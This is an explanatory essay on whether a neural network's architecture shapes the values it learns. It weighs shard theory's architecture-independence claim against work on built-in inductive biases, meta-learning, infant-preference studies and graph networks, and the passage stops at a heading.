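# Does a neural network's architecture affect the values it learns?

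## The claim that architecture does not matter, and what it means

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match the examples or receive reward. The architecture is the pattern of connections, including which ones must share a weight. Engineers choose it before training starts, and training doesn't change it.

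Convolutional networks and transformers come up often in what follows. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of its input, so a filter that detects an ear in one corner of a photograph also detects it in any other. The network combines information from distant parts of the picture only after several layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every part of the input can draw on every other part within a single layer. A mechanism called attention uses weights learned in training to compute, for each input, how much each part contributes.

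A network's initialisation is the set of weights it starts training with. These are usually random numbers, though they can also come from earlier training. A random seed is the number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different networks.

Here, a value is a lasting tendency to prefer some outcomes over others, including in situations the training did not cover. A network can have values in this sense whether or not it has feelings. Architecture clearly affects how fast and how well a network learns, but it is much less clear whether it also affects the values the network ends up with. One research programme, shard theory, has become associated with the view that architecture hardly affects them.

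### A claim reported at second hand

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of how rewards turn into values. Only its core claim matters for the question of architecture: learning strengthens the computations that led up to a reward, making them more likely to run again in similar circumstances. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward centre activates, and the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke, gain influence over later decisions. Many such episodes leave behind many influences, called shards, each specific to the circumstances that formed it. Values build up from these shards.

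In December 2022 Lawrence Chan summarised shard theory in nine theses. He was not part of Pope and Turner's team, and he warned that he was probably misrepresenting their programme in places. The sixth thesis is that value formation is "very path dependent and relatively architecture independent". A 2026 forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, opens with Chan's nine theses as the statement of the theory, but nobody in it discusses the part about architecture.

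Path dependence means that the final network depends on the order of its experiences and on chance events during training. Chan illustrates this with a simple learner that starts out expecting little reward from every option and always takes the one that currently looks best. The first option that gives any reward then looks better than every untried one, so the learner keeps choosing it forever. His example for architecture is that a sufficiently large transformer and a sufficiently large convolutional network, trained on the same data in the same order, should arrive at qualitatively similar values.

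Chan wrote only that shard theorists "sometimes" claim this. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an independent summary on which Turner commented at an early stage, does not include it among its main claims. That summary lists the initialisation, the learning algorithm and its details, the sequence of training tasks and the environment as the factors that determine a trained agent's character. It does not mention architecture in this list, unless the "details" of the learning algorithm are meant to include it. A later comment on the summary, comparing it with Chan's, describes architecture independence as a "sometimes-made claim" found in Chan's.

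Turner seems never to have put the claim in his own words. His long replies in the comments on Chan's summary are about how rewards and selection shape an agent. Pope came closer in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), where he wrote that architecture choices seem "values neutral" in a way that data choices do not. For example, he expected that replacing Adam, a widely used optimiser, with a newer one called LION would have very little effect on how nice a language model turns out, apart from any effect on how well training converges. An optimiser is the rule that updates the weights during training, so the example is not strictly about architecture, and the change is much smaller than going from a convolutional network to a transformer. Pope's statement reads as a softer version of what Chan reported, and it gives an expectation rather than a result. Neither Pope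 nor Turner appears to have revised the claim since.

Pope has a reason to want something like this claim to be true. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that the best way to align AI with human values is to have it form values, as far as possible, by the process that forms them in people. Brains and transformers have very different wiring. If wiring strongly affected which values result, the same process of reward and reinforcement could produce different values in a machine. Pope's answer relies on his view that the brain is a learner for which the genome mainly supplies the initialisation.

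Chan called the architecture claim very controversial. He contrasted it with a line of work that favors building helpful biases into networks, citing Lake and colleagues on human-like learning and Battaglia and colleagues on graph networks. He was "quite confused" about whether the claim is true. In its favor, many different architectures reach comparable capabilities at similar scale. But it seemed to him to contradict many published results, and in his own study of small networks that do modular addition, he had found mechanisms that depend heavily on the architecture. He also expected future architectures to differ mostly in how they combine large transformers, and thought those differences might matter more for values than existing ones do.

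### Where a value shows

A boy walks to school every morning with a friend, and they buy buns at a bakery on the way. After a year, his behavior fits at least two explanations, that he cares about the company or that he cares about the buns. Watching him longer on that street won't show which is right, because both predict the same walk. Then the friend's family moves, and the friend starts taking another road to school. The boy now has to choose between the friend and the bakery, and his choice is evidence of which he cares about more.

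Suppose a second boy had exactly the same experiences that year but made the opposite choice. Those experiences can't explain the difference, so something in the boys must. In machine learning, whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data is called inductive bias. Architecture is one source of it, along with the initialisation and the optimiser. Anyone who calls value formation architecture independent is betting that architecture has little effect on which rule the learner prefers.

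In the AXRP interview, Pope describes values as having two parts. The first is which plans a person thinks of. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although both would get her out. The second is how the person ranks those plans. An architecture could in principle affect either part, by making some plans easier to generate or by biasing the comparison between them.

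### The conditions in Chan's example

The claim does not specify how large "sufficiently large" is. Size matters because a small network may be unable to represent a rule. For instance, a shallow convolutional network with small filters cannot relate the top of a picture to the bottom, but a deeper one can. Greater size lets a network represent more rules, but does not by itself remove a preference among them, and that preference is what is at issue. The condition also makes the claim harder to refute, because a defender can reply that any two networks that disagree may have been too small. Experiments on tiny networks are therefore weaker evidence against the claim than they would be without this condition.

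Giving two networks the same training data is simple when the data is a fixed set of photographs or text. It is much harder in reinforcement learning, where a network acts, receives rewards and learns from the outcome, because the network's own actions determine what it sees next. If a transformer and a convolutional network explore the same game, their experiences will diverge as soon as their choices do. Keeping the data equal would mean training both on a recording of someone else's play. This is awkward for the claim that architecture does not matter, because shard theory is mainly about reinforcement learning, and the learner that never leaves its first rewarding route shows that a small early difference can have a large effect later.

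The demand for the same order follows from path dependence: if the sequence of experiences matters a great deal, a fair comparison has to keep it the same. But a transformer and a convolutional network cannot share an initialisation, because they have different sets of weights. Some difference due to chance will therefore always be mixed with any difference due to architecture. The sensible control is a second transformer trained with another random seed. If the two transformers differ from each other as much as either differs from the convolutional network, the experiment gives no reason to attribute the difference to architecture.

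That control also eases a tension in the sixth thesis. If the order of examples can change the values a network learns, a complete change of architecture might be expected to change them too. The two claims are consistent if "relatively" means that architecture matters less than experience, or that it adds little to the variation that chance already produces. Even if values are architecture-independent in this sense, a transformer and a convolutional network could learn quite different values, as long as two transformers would also differ that much.

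"Qualitatively similar" is the loosest of the conditions, and Chan proposed no measure for it. It presumably allows two networks to hold the same preferences with different strengths, but it can hardly allow them to rank the main outcomes in opposite order. Many cases fall between these two, and people on either side of the debate could decide in their own favour how much difference an experiment should tolerate.

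### What is left when capabilities and rewards are equal

A 2024 defence of shard theory adds a further condition to the claim that architecture does not matter, that capabilities and reward signals are held constant. *Shard Theory* (2024), an online essay on whether the theory holds for humans, had suggested that a dog exposed to a person's experiences would still end up with different values. A reader defending the theory replied that a dog cannot have a person's experiences, if only because it has a tail. But the reader agreed that a human who grew up with a dog's brain would have different values, for two reasons. The brain contains the circuits that issue rewards, and a dog's circuits reward different tastes and smells. The brain also limits what a person can learn to do, and someone who never learns to read is unlikely to value reading. On this view, deafness would affect a person's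 values in the same way whether it came from a defect of the ear or of the brain.

This is one reader's interpretation, and neither Pope nor Turner appears to have endorsed it. It is still the most careful statement of the claim in the discussion, and it resembles Pope's exception for convergence.

The qualification about rewards barely narrows the claim for artificial networks, because programmers normally supply the reward from outside and can give the same one to any architecture. The qualification about capabilities narrows it more. The most obvious way for wiring to shape values is by making some things easy to learn and others hard, and the qualification excludes much of that effect. The remaining claim is that two equally able networks that receive the same rewards will break ties in roughly the same way. This could well be false, since a network may be able to recognise both the friend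 and the bakery and still rely on one of them.

To test the claim, researchers have to measure capability separately from choice. Otherwise, a defender can attribute every difference in choice to a hidden difference in capability. One reasonable check is to train each network on each cue alone. If both architectures learn both cues, inability does not explain why they later follow different ones. It is harder to decide how to treat a case where one network learns the first cue much sooner than the other. If learning speed counts as a capability, the claim becomes nearly empty, because a readiness to learn one rule before another is a large part of inductive bias. It seems better to count only what a network can do at the end of training.

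Daniel Filan raised a human version of the same problem when he interviewed Pope on AXRP. He pointed out that people also think first of what they have done before or find easy, which has little to do with values. Pope answered that part of the difference lies in which tendencies people endorse in themselves and in one another. For example, a programmer wants to go on being a good person, but would not mind a pill that left her better at JavaScript than at Python. That distinction may work for people, but it is hard to see how to apply it to a network that sorts photographs.

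### Three ways for two networks to agree

"Similar values" can mean similar behaviour on familiar inputs, similar internal mechanisms, or similar choices in new situations. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Agreement on familiar inputs is the easiest kind to find. Any two networks that have learned their training task well will give mostly the same answers on examples like those they trained on, and Chan's observation that different architectures reach comparable capabilities is largely about this kind of agreement. It is almost no evidence about the networks' values, because networks with different values can give the same answers on familiar inputs.

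A network's internal mechanism is the way it computes its answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a growing body of research finding that different AI models can develop similar representations, meaning similar internal ways of encoding a thing such as a dog. That is suggestive, but a representation concerns what a network can tell apart, and two networks could encode dogs alike while one favours them and the other avoids them. Chan took the different mechanisms he saw in small networks as a sign that the networks would also generalise differently. They might, but different procedures can also give the same answer to every question, as with long division and repeated subtraction.

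Choices in new situations come closest to values as defined here, and researchers usually examine them with a cue-conflict test. The experimenter takes two features that always agreed in training, makes them disagree, and records which one the network follows. If a transformer and a convolutional network with the same training reliably follow different features, and differ more than two seeds of one architecture do, that is evidence against the claim that architecture does not matter, at least in that case. A network that labels a picture by its texture rather than its shape has a lasting tendency that training did not dictate, but it is not choosing between outcomes as the boy was. The result therefore bears on values only to the extent that the same biases carry over to systems that act.

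## The proposal to build human-like starting knowledge into machines

Chan compared the architecture claim with work by researchers who want to give machines some of the knowledge and habits of thought that people have early in life. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argues for this at length. Its four authors study human cognition, and *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the essay in 2017 with many commentaries.

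They begin by observing that people learn new concepts and tasks from very little data, while the neural networks of the time needed a great deal. They attribute the difference to what people already have when they start: a basic grasp of how objects move and what other people want, models of cause and effect, the ability to build new ideas out of familiar parts, and practice at learning itself. They conclude that a machine meant to learn and think as people do should have these too.

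The essay is about learning and thinking and contains no claim about which values a machine would end up with, so it is only indirectly relevant to the claim about architecture. If a network needs a particular structure to generalise as people do, then networks with different structures can learn different things from the same data.

### Handwritten characters and a game about igloos

A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar letter can usually recognise it in someone else's handwriting. She can also copy it, break it into strokes, and invent new letters that would fit the same alphabet. Networks could already read familiar characters about as well as people. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, the best networks misread only 0.2% of the images, but they had trained on 6,000 examples of each digit.

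Lake and colleagues therefore compared how well people and machines recognised new characters after seeing one example of each. Convolutional networks that had first practised on about 150 characters from five other alphabets made errors 23% of the time, compared with 4% for people. After practising on thirty alphabets, the networks still made two to three times as many errors as people.

Three researchers connected with the proposal built a program called Bayesian Program Learning, which matched people on this test after practising on only five alphabets. It treats a character as a short set of drawing instructions, in which small pen movements combine into strokes and rules about position join the strokes. When shown a new letter, the program looks for the instructions most likely to have produced it. This is good evidence that the right structure reduces the need for data. It is weaker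 evidence about where the structure has to come from, because the designers put some of it in by hand and wrote that people might learn it instead.

The other test is Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player hops between moving ice floes to collect the pieces of an igloo, avoids birds and bears, and must enter the finished igloo before time runs out. Lake and colleagues looked at how the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, had learned to play it. DQN is a convolutional network that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning, using only the screen pixels and the game score. It reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games, but did badly on Frostbite, which requires planning several steps ahead. Human level was based on the scores of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours.

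| Player | Time spent on Frostbite | Score relative to the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | about 1.5% |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| DQN with smarter replay of past experience | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| The same | 116 hours | 19% |
| The same | 231 hours | 46% |
| The same | full training | 83% |
| DQN with smarter replay and more efficient weight sharing | full training | 96% |

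Two of the authors also tried the game, after each watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 7,810 points after 15 minutes of practice and the other 6,710 after no more than 20, while the professional had averaged 4,335. This was an informal test of two people who had thought hard about the game, but the gap is so large that it would probably remain in a better experiment.

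The table describes systems from 2015 and 2016, and in that short period the scores rose from under 10% to 96% without any of the proposed ingredients. One of the improvements was an architectural change in how the network shared its weights. This change made the network better at getting points, but there is no reason to think it changed the network's goal, so it is an example of architecture affecting capability rather than goals.

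A reviewer of an early draft objected that people and DQN were not really doing the same task. DQN started from nothing, whereas a person comes to Frostbite after years of dealing with objects, other people and other games. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch. A difference in earlier experience is a difference in data, so someone who thinks architecture matters little could accept every figure in the table and attribute the gap to what the human players had already learned.

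### One model of the game, many goals

The essay comes closest to discussing goals when it lists new ways to play Frostbite. A player might try to get the lowest possible score, die as quickly as possible, or beat a friend narrowly enough not to embarrass them. Someone who understands the game can switch to any of these goals almost immediately. DQN would need retraining, because it has learned only which action leads to a high score in each situation.

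Lake and colleagues attribute the human ability to planning with a model of the world. The player knows what happens when she jumps on a floe or touches a bird. This knowledge doesn't depend on her current goal, so she can use it to work out what to do when given a new one. A machine designed this way would keep its model of the world separate from its goals.

That makes the essay unexpected evidence against the claim that architecture affects values. It calls for machines that can use their knowledge for any goal, including losing on purpose. If such machines were built, two with the same ingredients could still pursue opposite goals, and the difference would have to come from something else, such as their rewards.

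### Where the ingredients might come from

Babies show some of this knowledge early. By two months, and perhaps sooner, they expect objects to keep existing when out of sight, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through one another. By about six months, they expect a liquid to pass through some barriers that would stop a solid. Lake and colleagues suggest that the mind runs something like a video game's physics software, a rough simulation good enough to predict whether a tower of blocks will fall.

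PhysNet, a convolutional network from researchers at Facebook, could also make this prediction. It did as well as people on photographs of real towers and better on computer-generated ones. But it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes to learn one judgement about towers of two to four blocks. People can also predict what would happen if someone glued two of the blocks together, or if the red ones were much heavier than the rest.

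The remaining ingredients concern how a learner adds to what it knows:

- A causal model represents how something came about. Such a model of a letter describes the movements of the pen as well as the marks on the paper.
- Compositionality is the ability to make new ideas out of familiar parts. A person who knows wheels, platforms and handlebars can make sense of a strange two-wheeled vehicle at first sight.
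- Learning to learn means that experience with earlier tasks makes later, related ones easier. After seeing many letters, people know how much one person's version of a letter tends to differ from another's, which a single example could never tell them.

The paper states that an ingredient need not be innate. It is "agnostic" about where the ingredient comes from, and claims only that the ingredient plays an important part in human learning, "whether learned, built in, or enriched".

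Some researchers hoped that a large enough network with enough data would develop this knowledge by itself. Lake and colleagues thought that training a fixed architecture in the usual way might never produce the right representations, however much data the network had. They thought it might be necessary to change the architecture itself, as evolution did by trial and error over millions of years.

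This part of the essay most directly opposes the view that architecture hardly matters. However, it is a conjecture about what a network can learn. Someone who holds that view only about equally capable networks could accept the conjecture and still expect those networks to have similar values.

### Reading goals and preferring helpers

Intuitive psychology, the early grasp of other people's minds, is the ingredient directly linked to values. Suppose one figure is moving towards a box and another blocks its path. A baby might follow a simple rule and dislike whoever blocks someone's path. But the box could contain something dangerous that the first figure doesn't know about, in which case the second figure is protecting the first. Or the first figure might know about the danger and want the box anyway. The rule would need another exception for each such case.

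Lake and colleagues prefer an account in which people work backwards from behaviour to the reasons for it. An observer assumes that others choose fairly efficient ways of getting what they want, and looks for the combination of beliefs and desires that would make the action sensible. In Frostbite, someone using this reasoning can watch an expert steer around the birds and infer that they are dangerous, without losing a life to one.

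A machine could recognize people's goals without sharing them. A swindler, for example, needs to understand what people want at least as well as a nurse does. Excellent intuitive psychology would give a machine more ways to help and to harm people, but would not by itself determine which it preferred.

But some of the evidence the essay cites comes from experiments on what babies prefer. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants of 6 and 10 months a puppet that tried and failed to climb a steep hill. One puppet then bumped the climber up the hill and another bumped it down, according to *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015). When the infants could reach for one of the two, most chose the helper. In further trials they chose the helper over a neutral puppet, and the neutral puppet over the hinderer. According to *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*,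 a 2012 critique, the original researchers concluded that the ability to judge others by how they treat third parties is innate.

If that were right, it would be important to the question of values, because babies would have a preference about how individuals treat each other before anyone had taught them one. The critics proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and babies may just like whichever puppet they associate with the bouncing. Hamlin responded with new experiments that set bouncing against social cues, and reported that the preference for helpers depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

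Attempts to repeat the findings have mostly failed. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried to reproduce a related study in which 75% of 9-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. Their two attempts, run by separate teams of experimenters, both failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment using animated videos, with detailed advice from Hamlin. Exactly 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

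Lucca and colleagues then coordinated a much larger replication of the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. Their analysis included 567 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old. Among those who saw a puppet trying to climb, about 49% chose the helper, as expected if they were choosing at random.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with 11-month-olds looking longer at helpers than at hinderers. The experimenters adapted a scene with a ball rather than the hill, and measured looking rather than reaching. They suggest that looking may be the more sensitive measure, because each child makes only one forced choice when reaching. Their evidence on how infants judge a character who sometimes helps and sometimes hinders was mixed.

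The large replication probably deserves the most weight. It does not rule out a weak preference for helpers, or one that appears later or only in some situations, but the original result is no longer strong evidence that infants are born preferring helpers. Even a reliable preference at six months would not show that it is inborn, because by then a baby has been fed, carried and comforted for six months. These doubts do not apply to all of intuitive psychology, because the evidence that infants expect others to pursue goals efficiently comes from other experiments.

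### The dispute over what to build in

Most of the commentators accepted the list of ingredients and argued about how a machine should get them. In *Building machines that learn and think for themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind preferred to let machines learn their own models, with as little engineering by hand as possible. They doubted that anyone could write down the structure of human dialogue or Japanese cuisine the way researchers had written down pen strokes. They also questioned whether Bayesian Program Learning needed less experience than a neural network, because its designers had drawn on a lifetime of looking at handwriting to decide what to build in, so in a sense the program depended on their experience too.

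The DeepMind group was also willing to build in some very general assumptions, including some about objects and their relations, and leave the rest to learning. They pointed out that convolutional networks already have one such assumption built into their weights, that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Research on graph networks, which Chan also cited, grew out of the same approach.

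Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues (2017), in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, went further and saw no need to build in either rules for combining symbols or knowledge of particular subjects. In their view, DQN learned slowly because it trained on each game separately and could not use anything learned elsewhere. They expected networks to become fast learners through practice on many related tasks. Cooper, a psychologist at Birkbeck, similarly objected to judging networks by their lack of common sense before they had been given the broad experience of a growing child.

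Spelke and Blass (2017), in *Intelligent machines and human minds*, took the opposite position. They cited studies in which some young animals, raised under controlled conditions, could keep track of a hidden object the first time they met one, before experience could have taught them how. They argued that people probably start from similar knowledge, since evolution works by modifying what is already there. The animal studies are stronger evidence for innateness than studies of 6-month-old babies, but they concern space, objects and the recognition of other agents, and have little bearing on which outcomes an animal prefers.

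Other commentators wrote about motivation, which the essay covers in only one short paragraph. Güss and Dörner (2017), in *The importance of motivation and emotion for explaining human cognition*, argued that a theory of human intelligence has to explain where goals come from, and proposed that they come from needs, such as those for food, company and a sense of competence. Baldassarre, Santucci and colleagues (2017), in *The architecture challenge*, argued that much of the brain's intelligence lies in its architecture, including the structures that generate motivation and give things their value. This is much closer to a claim that architecture shapes values than anything in the essay, but it is about brains, whose wiring, unlike that of most artificial networks, includes the source of reward.

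Lake and colleagues replied in *Ingredients of intelligence* (2017) that they had not meant to take a strong stance on nature versus nurture. They did have views on the matter, but they thought an ingredient's role was more important than its origin for the next phase of AI research. They repeated their doubt that genuine intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and compositionality would emerge from ordinary training of a fairly generic network, and suggested that it might be necessary to search through different architectures, which would take far more computation. They preferred to study starting ingredients and learning methods together, and to build in only a few ingredients with strong evidence behind them. On emotion, they said they did not know how to turn a description of unease into a working part of a machine that makes decisions.

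At a public debate, the moderator, philosopher David Chalmers, asked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, about a list of candidates for innate machinery that included representations of objects. LeCun said that none of them need to be innate. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which reports the exchange, calls a default preference for little or no innate machinery "close-minded". To the common argument that networks can make up for evolution with more training, it replies that evolution produces machinery with knowledge already in it, so an appeal to evolution supports innate knowledge.

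That answer rebuts the claim that learners need no prior knowledge, but it does not show that the knowledge must be in the network's wiring. The knowledge could also be in the starting weights, and researchers have since found ways to put it there.

### Putting a bias into the starting weights

The general method is meta-learning, in which a network practises learning. Hansen and colleagues described how a network can learn to learn from a single example. Its designers give it a long series of small problems, and in each one it must learn something new from very little data. Ordinary, slow training makes it better at solving problems of this kind. Someone who sees the network only after this training will see how fast it learns but won't see the long practice that made this possible.

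In 2023 Lake himself used the method in a paper with the linguist Marco Baroni. *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* describes a task in which people saw made-up words paired with rows of coloured circles. Some words stood for a colour, and others for an operation such as repeating a colour three times. People then had to respond to new combinations of the words, and they got about four in five right.

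Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on many small puzzles of this type. The meanings of the words changed from one puzzle to the next, so to do well the network had to work them out from each puzzle's examples and combine them, rather than memorise them. It ended up about as accurate as people and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. It therefore acquired a human-like preference for combining parts systematically, without an architecture specially designed for compositionality. It still failed at kinds of generalisation that its training had not covered, such as producing much longer outputs.

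Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths made the separation between wiring and bias even clearer in *Modeling Rapid Language Learning by Distilling Bayesian Priors into Artificial Neural Networks*, which appeared in 2025. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a list of how probable each hypothesis is before any evidence comes in. Given a few sentences that fit several possible grammars, it favours the grammar that had the higher probability at the start, unless the sentences count against it. The prior is thus an inductive bias written out in full. McCoy and Griffiths wanted to give the same bias to an ordinary neural network, and they did it in the following way:

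1. They wrote down a prior over simple artificial languages. It works like a recipe that can produce endless different languages, some of them more often than others.
2. They drew one language at random from the prior and produced some example strings from it.
3. A temporary copy of the network trained on those strings in the usual way, by small changes to its weights.
4. They tested the copy on new strings from the same language and calculated how different starting weights would have led to fewer errors.
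5. They moved the original network's starting weights slightly in that direction, discarded the copy, and began again with another language.

After training on tens of thousands of languages, the network has starting weights that let it learn a language the prior favours from a few examples, though the weights don't contain any particular language. The resulting network could learn new artificial languages from a handful of examples, much as the Bayesian learner does. It could also go on to learn from millions of words of English, which would be impractical for the Bayesian learner.

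The network was a long short-term memory network, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. Distillation did not change its architecture. A copy with random starting weights and a copy with the distilled ones can learn different rules for a language from the same few strings. This difference in inductive bias comes entirely from the initialisation.

This makes the supposed conflict between Lake and colleagues and the architecture claim much weaker. People may well depend on strong starting biases, as the essay argues, but those biases can be stored in the weights of a fairly ordinary network. That is consistent with Pope's view that the genome mainly provides the brain's initialisation, but it does not prove the architecture claim. To test the claim, researchers could distil the same prior into several architectures and see whether they all learn the same language when the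 examples fit more than one. They would then need to run a similar test on preferences between outcomes, since a bias towards certain grammars is not a value.

Both of these methods need someone to design the practice problems, and a critic could say that the designers are still building in the answer. The evidence from video is less open to that objection. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, studied V-JEPA, a transformer that trains by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts a more abstract description of the hidden part rather than every pixel, and it learns how to form these descriptions during the same training.

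They tested it much as psychologists test babies. They showed the network pairs of short films, one of a possible event and one of an impossible one, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and measured how far each film departed from the network's predictions. On one standard set of films, the impossible event departed further in nearly every pair. Even a version trained on about a week of video did better than chance. An untrained network did not show this ability, so the architecture alone could not account for it.

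The result goes only partly against the doubts that Lake and colleagues had expressed about learning physics from a generic network. V-JEPA was much less reliable on another set of films, and it had trouble with events that depend on how objects interact, such as collisions. Detecting that something has gone wrong is also easier than answering the essay's questions about glued or heavier blocks. Networks that predicted pixels scored much closer to chance, although they were also transformers trained on video. What a network had to predict therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, even when the basic architecture was similar.

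## Graph networks and reasoning about relations

In Chan's other example of research at odds with the architecture claim, the helpful bias is again in the network's architecture. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, argued that a network generalises better if its structure makes it treat the world as separate things with relations between them. The team, most of whom were at DeepMind, wanted machines to handle new situations by recombining familiar parts, an ability called combinatorial generalisation. For example, someone who has never been to San Diego can still plan a trip there because she already knows how to catch a plane and find a restaurant.

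The experiments in this line of research measured correct answers or points, how quickly a network learned, and how well it handled unfamiliar cases, but none measured values. The results are relevant to values only insofar as they show which rule a network learns from its data.

### What each kind of layer assumes

Battaglia and colleagues use "relational inductive bias" to mean any inductive bias that constrains how entities can interact during learning, though they say this is not a precise, formal definition. They then compare the assumptions built into the standard components of neural networks.

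| Layer | Entities | Which entities interact directly | What can change without changing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Single units | All of them | Nothing |
| Convolutional | Positions in a grid, such as pixels | Neighbours | Where in the picture a pattern appears |
| Recurrent | Steps in a sequence | Each step and the one before | When a pattern occurs |
| Graph network | Nodes | Nodes joined by an edge | The order in which nodes and edges are listed |

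A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, so it has almost no built-in assumptions about the data. A recurrent layer processes a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at each step. The more assumptions a layer has built in, the less it has to learn if they are true of the data, but false assumptions can make the network worse.

A network may have to learn to ignore some features of its input, such as order. The centre of mass of a solar system doesn't depend on which planet is listed first. But a fully connected network that has learned to find it from one ordering may get it wrong for another, and in the worst case it has to learn every ordering separately. Three planets have 6 orderings, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

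### One round of message passing

A graph network works on a graph, which consists of nodes, edges that each run from a sender node to a receiver node, and one global value for the whole system. Battaglia and colleagues build their networks out of blocks that take in a graph and return an updated one. In the formulas below, e is the value of an edge, v the value of a node and u the global value, and a dash marks an updated value:

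1. Edges: eₖ′ = φᵉ(eₖ, vᵣ, vₛ, u), where r and s are the receiver and sender of edge k.
2. Pooling: mᵢ = ρ(all eₖ′ that arrive at node i).
3. Nodes: vᵢ′ = φᵛ(mᵢ, vᵢ, u).
4. Global value: u′ = φᵘ(ρ(all eₖ′), ρ(all vᵢ′), u).

The three φ functions are usually small neural networks, and training sets their weights. The block uses the same φᵉ for every edge and the same φᵛ for every node. Each ρ is a function such as a sum, average or maximum, whose result doesn't depend on the order of its inputs.

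Suppose three balls, A, B and C, lie on a line at positions 1, 2 and 4. A spring of stiffness 1 joins A to B, and a spring of stiffness 2 joins B to C. Each ball is a node, and each spring becomes two edges, one in each direction. This example uses fixed formulas instead of learned functions. An edge's new value is the sender's position minus the receiver's, multiplied by the spring's stiffness. Each node adds up the new values of its incoming edges and moves by a tenth of the total. The global value is the sum of the new positions.

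- The edge from B to A gets 1 × (2 − 1) = 1, and the edge from A to B gets −1.
- The edge from C to B gets 2 × (4 − 2) = 4, and the edge from B to C gets −4.
- The totals are 1 at A, −1 + 4 = 3 at B, and −4 at C.
- A moves to 1.1, B to 2.3 and C to 3.6, and the global value is 7.

C has no effect on A in this round, because no edge joins them. If C had started at 8, A would still have moved to 1.1. The difference would reach A through B in the second round, when A would move to 1.3 instead of 1.22. Battaglia and colleagues call this process message passing, and each additional round lets information travel one edge further.

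If we list the same balls in the opposite order, the positions become 4, 2 and 1, and the stiffer spring joins the first two nodes in the list. Every edge still compares the same two balls, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The new positions are 3.6, 2.3 and 1.1, so each ball ends up where it did before, and the global value is still 7.

A fully connected unit has one weight for each place in the list, so its output can change when the same three balls are listed in a different order. With weights of 3, 1 and 2, it gives 3×1 + 1×2 + 2×4 = 13 for the original list and 3×4 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 16 for the reversed list. Training could make the order irrelevant by making the three weights equal, but the wiring does not require equal weights.

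Suppose every training example listed the balls from left to right. Both networks could fit those examples perfectly and still make different predictions when given a reversed list. The architecture would then determine something the data left open, which is whether two lists describe the same scene. That is very different from determining a preference between outcomes.

Graph networks also have limits. Battaglia and colleagues note that message passing cannot distinguish certain different graphs, and that graphs are an awkward way to represent recursion or "if" statements. Graph networks also need a graph as input, but a photograph does not come divided into nodes and edges, and in 2018 no single method could reliably extract them.

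### Questions about pictures

A simpler design from the year before avoids part of this problem by comparing everything with everything. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, described the relation network, which computes

answer = f( Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) ),

where the sum covers every pair of objects oᵢ and oⱼ, and q is a numerical code for the question. Both f and g are small fully connected networks. Because g is the same for every pair, the network learns how to compare two objects only once. An ordinary fully connected network looking at n objects would have to learn the comparison n² times. To get the objects, Santoro and colleagues ran the picture through a convolutional network and counted each cell of the resulting grid as an object, whether or not it matched a real one.

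They tested this on CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders with questions about them. Some questions are about one object, such as what colour a sphere is. Others require comparing objects, such as whether anything made of rubber is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | All questions | One object's attribute | Comparing attributes | Counting |
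|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 86.7 |
| Guessing from the type of question | 41.8 | 36.0 | 51.3 | 34.6 |
| Best earlier network | 68.5 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| The same design, tuned and retrained by Santoro and colleagues | 76.6 | 82.6 | 75.4 | 64.4 |
| With a relation network | 95.5 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 90.1 |

The best earlier network described single objects fairly well but did hardly better than guessing on comparisons. Better tuning and training raised the same design's accuracy on comparisons from 52.3% to 75.4%, and adding the relation network raised it by about the same amount again. So roughly half of the shortfall that first seemed to come from the architecture came from how the earlier researchers had trained the network.

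### Gluing block towers

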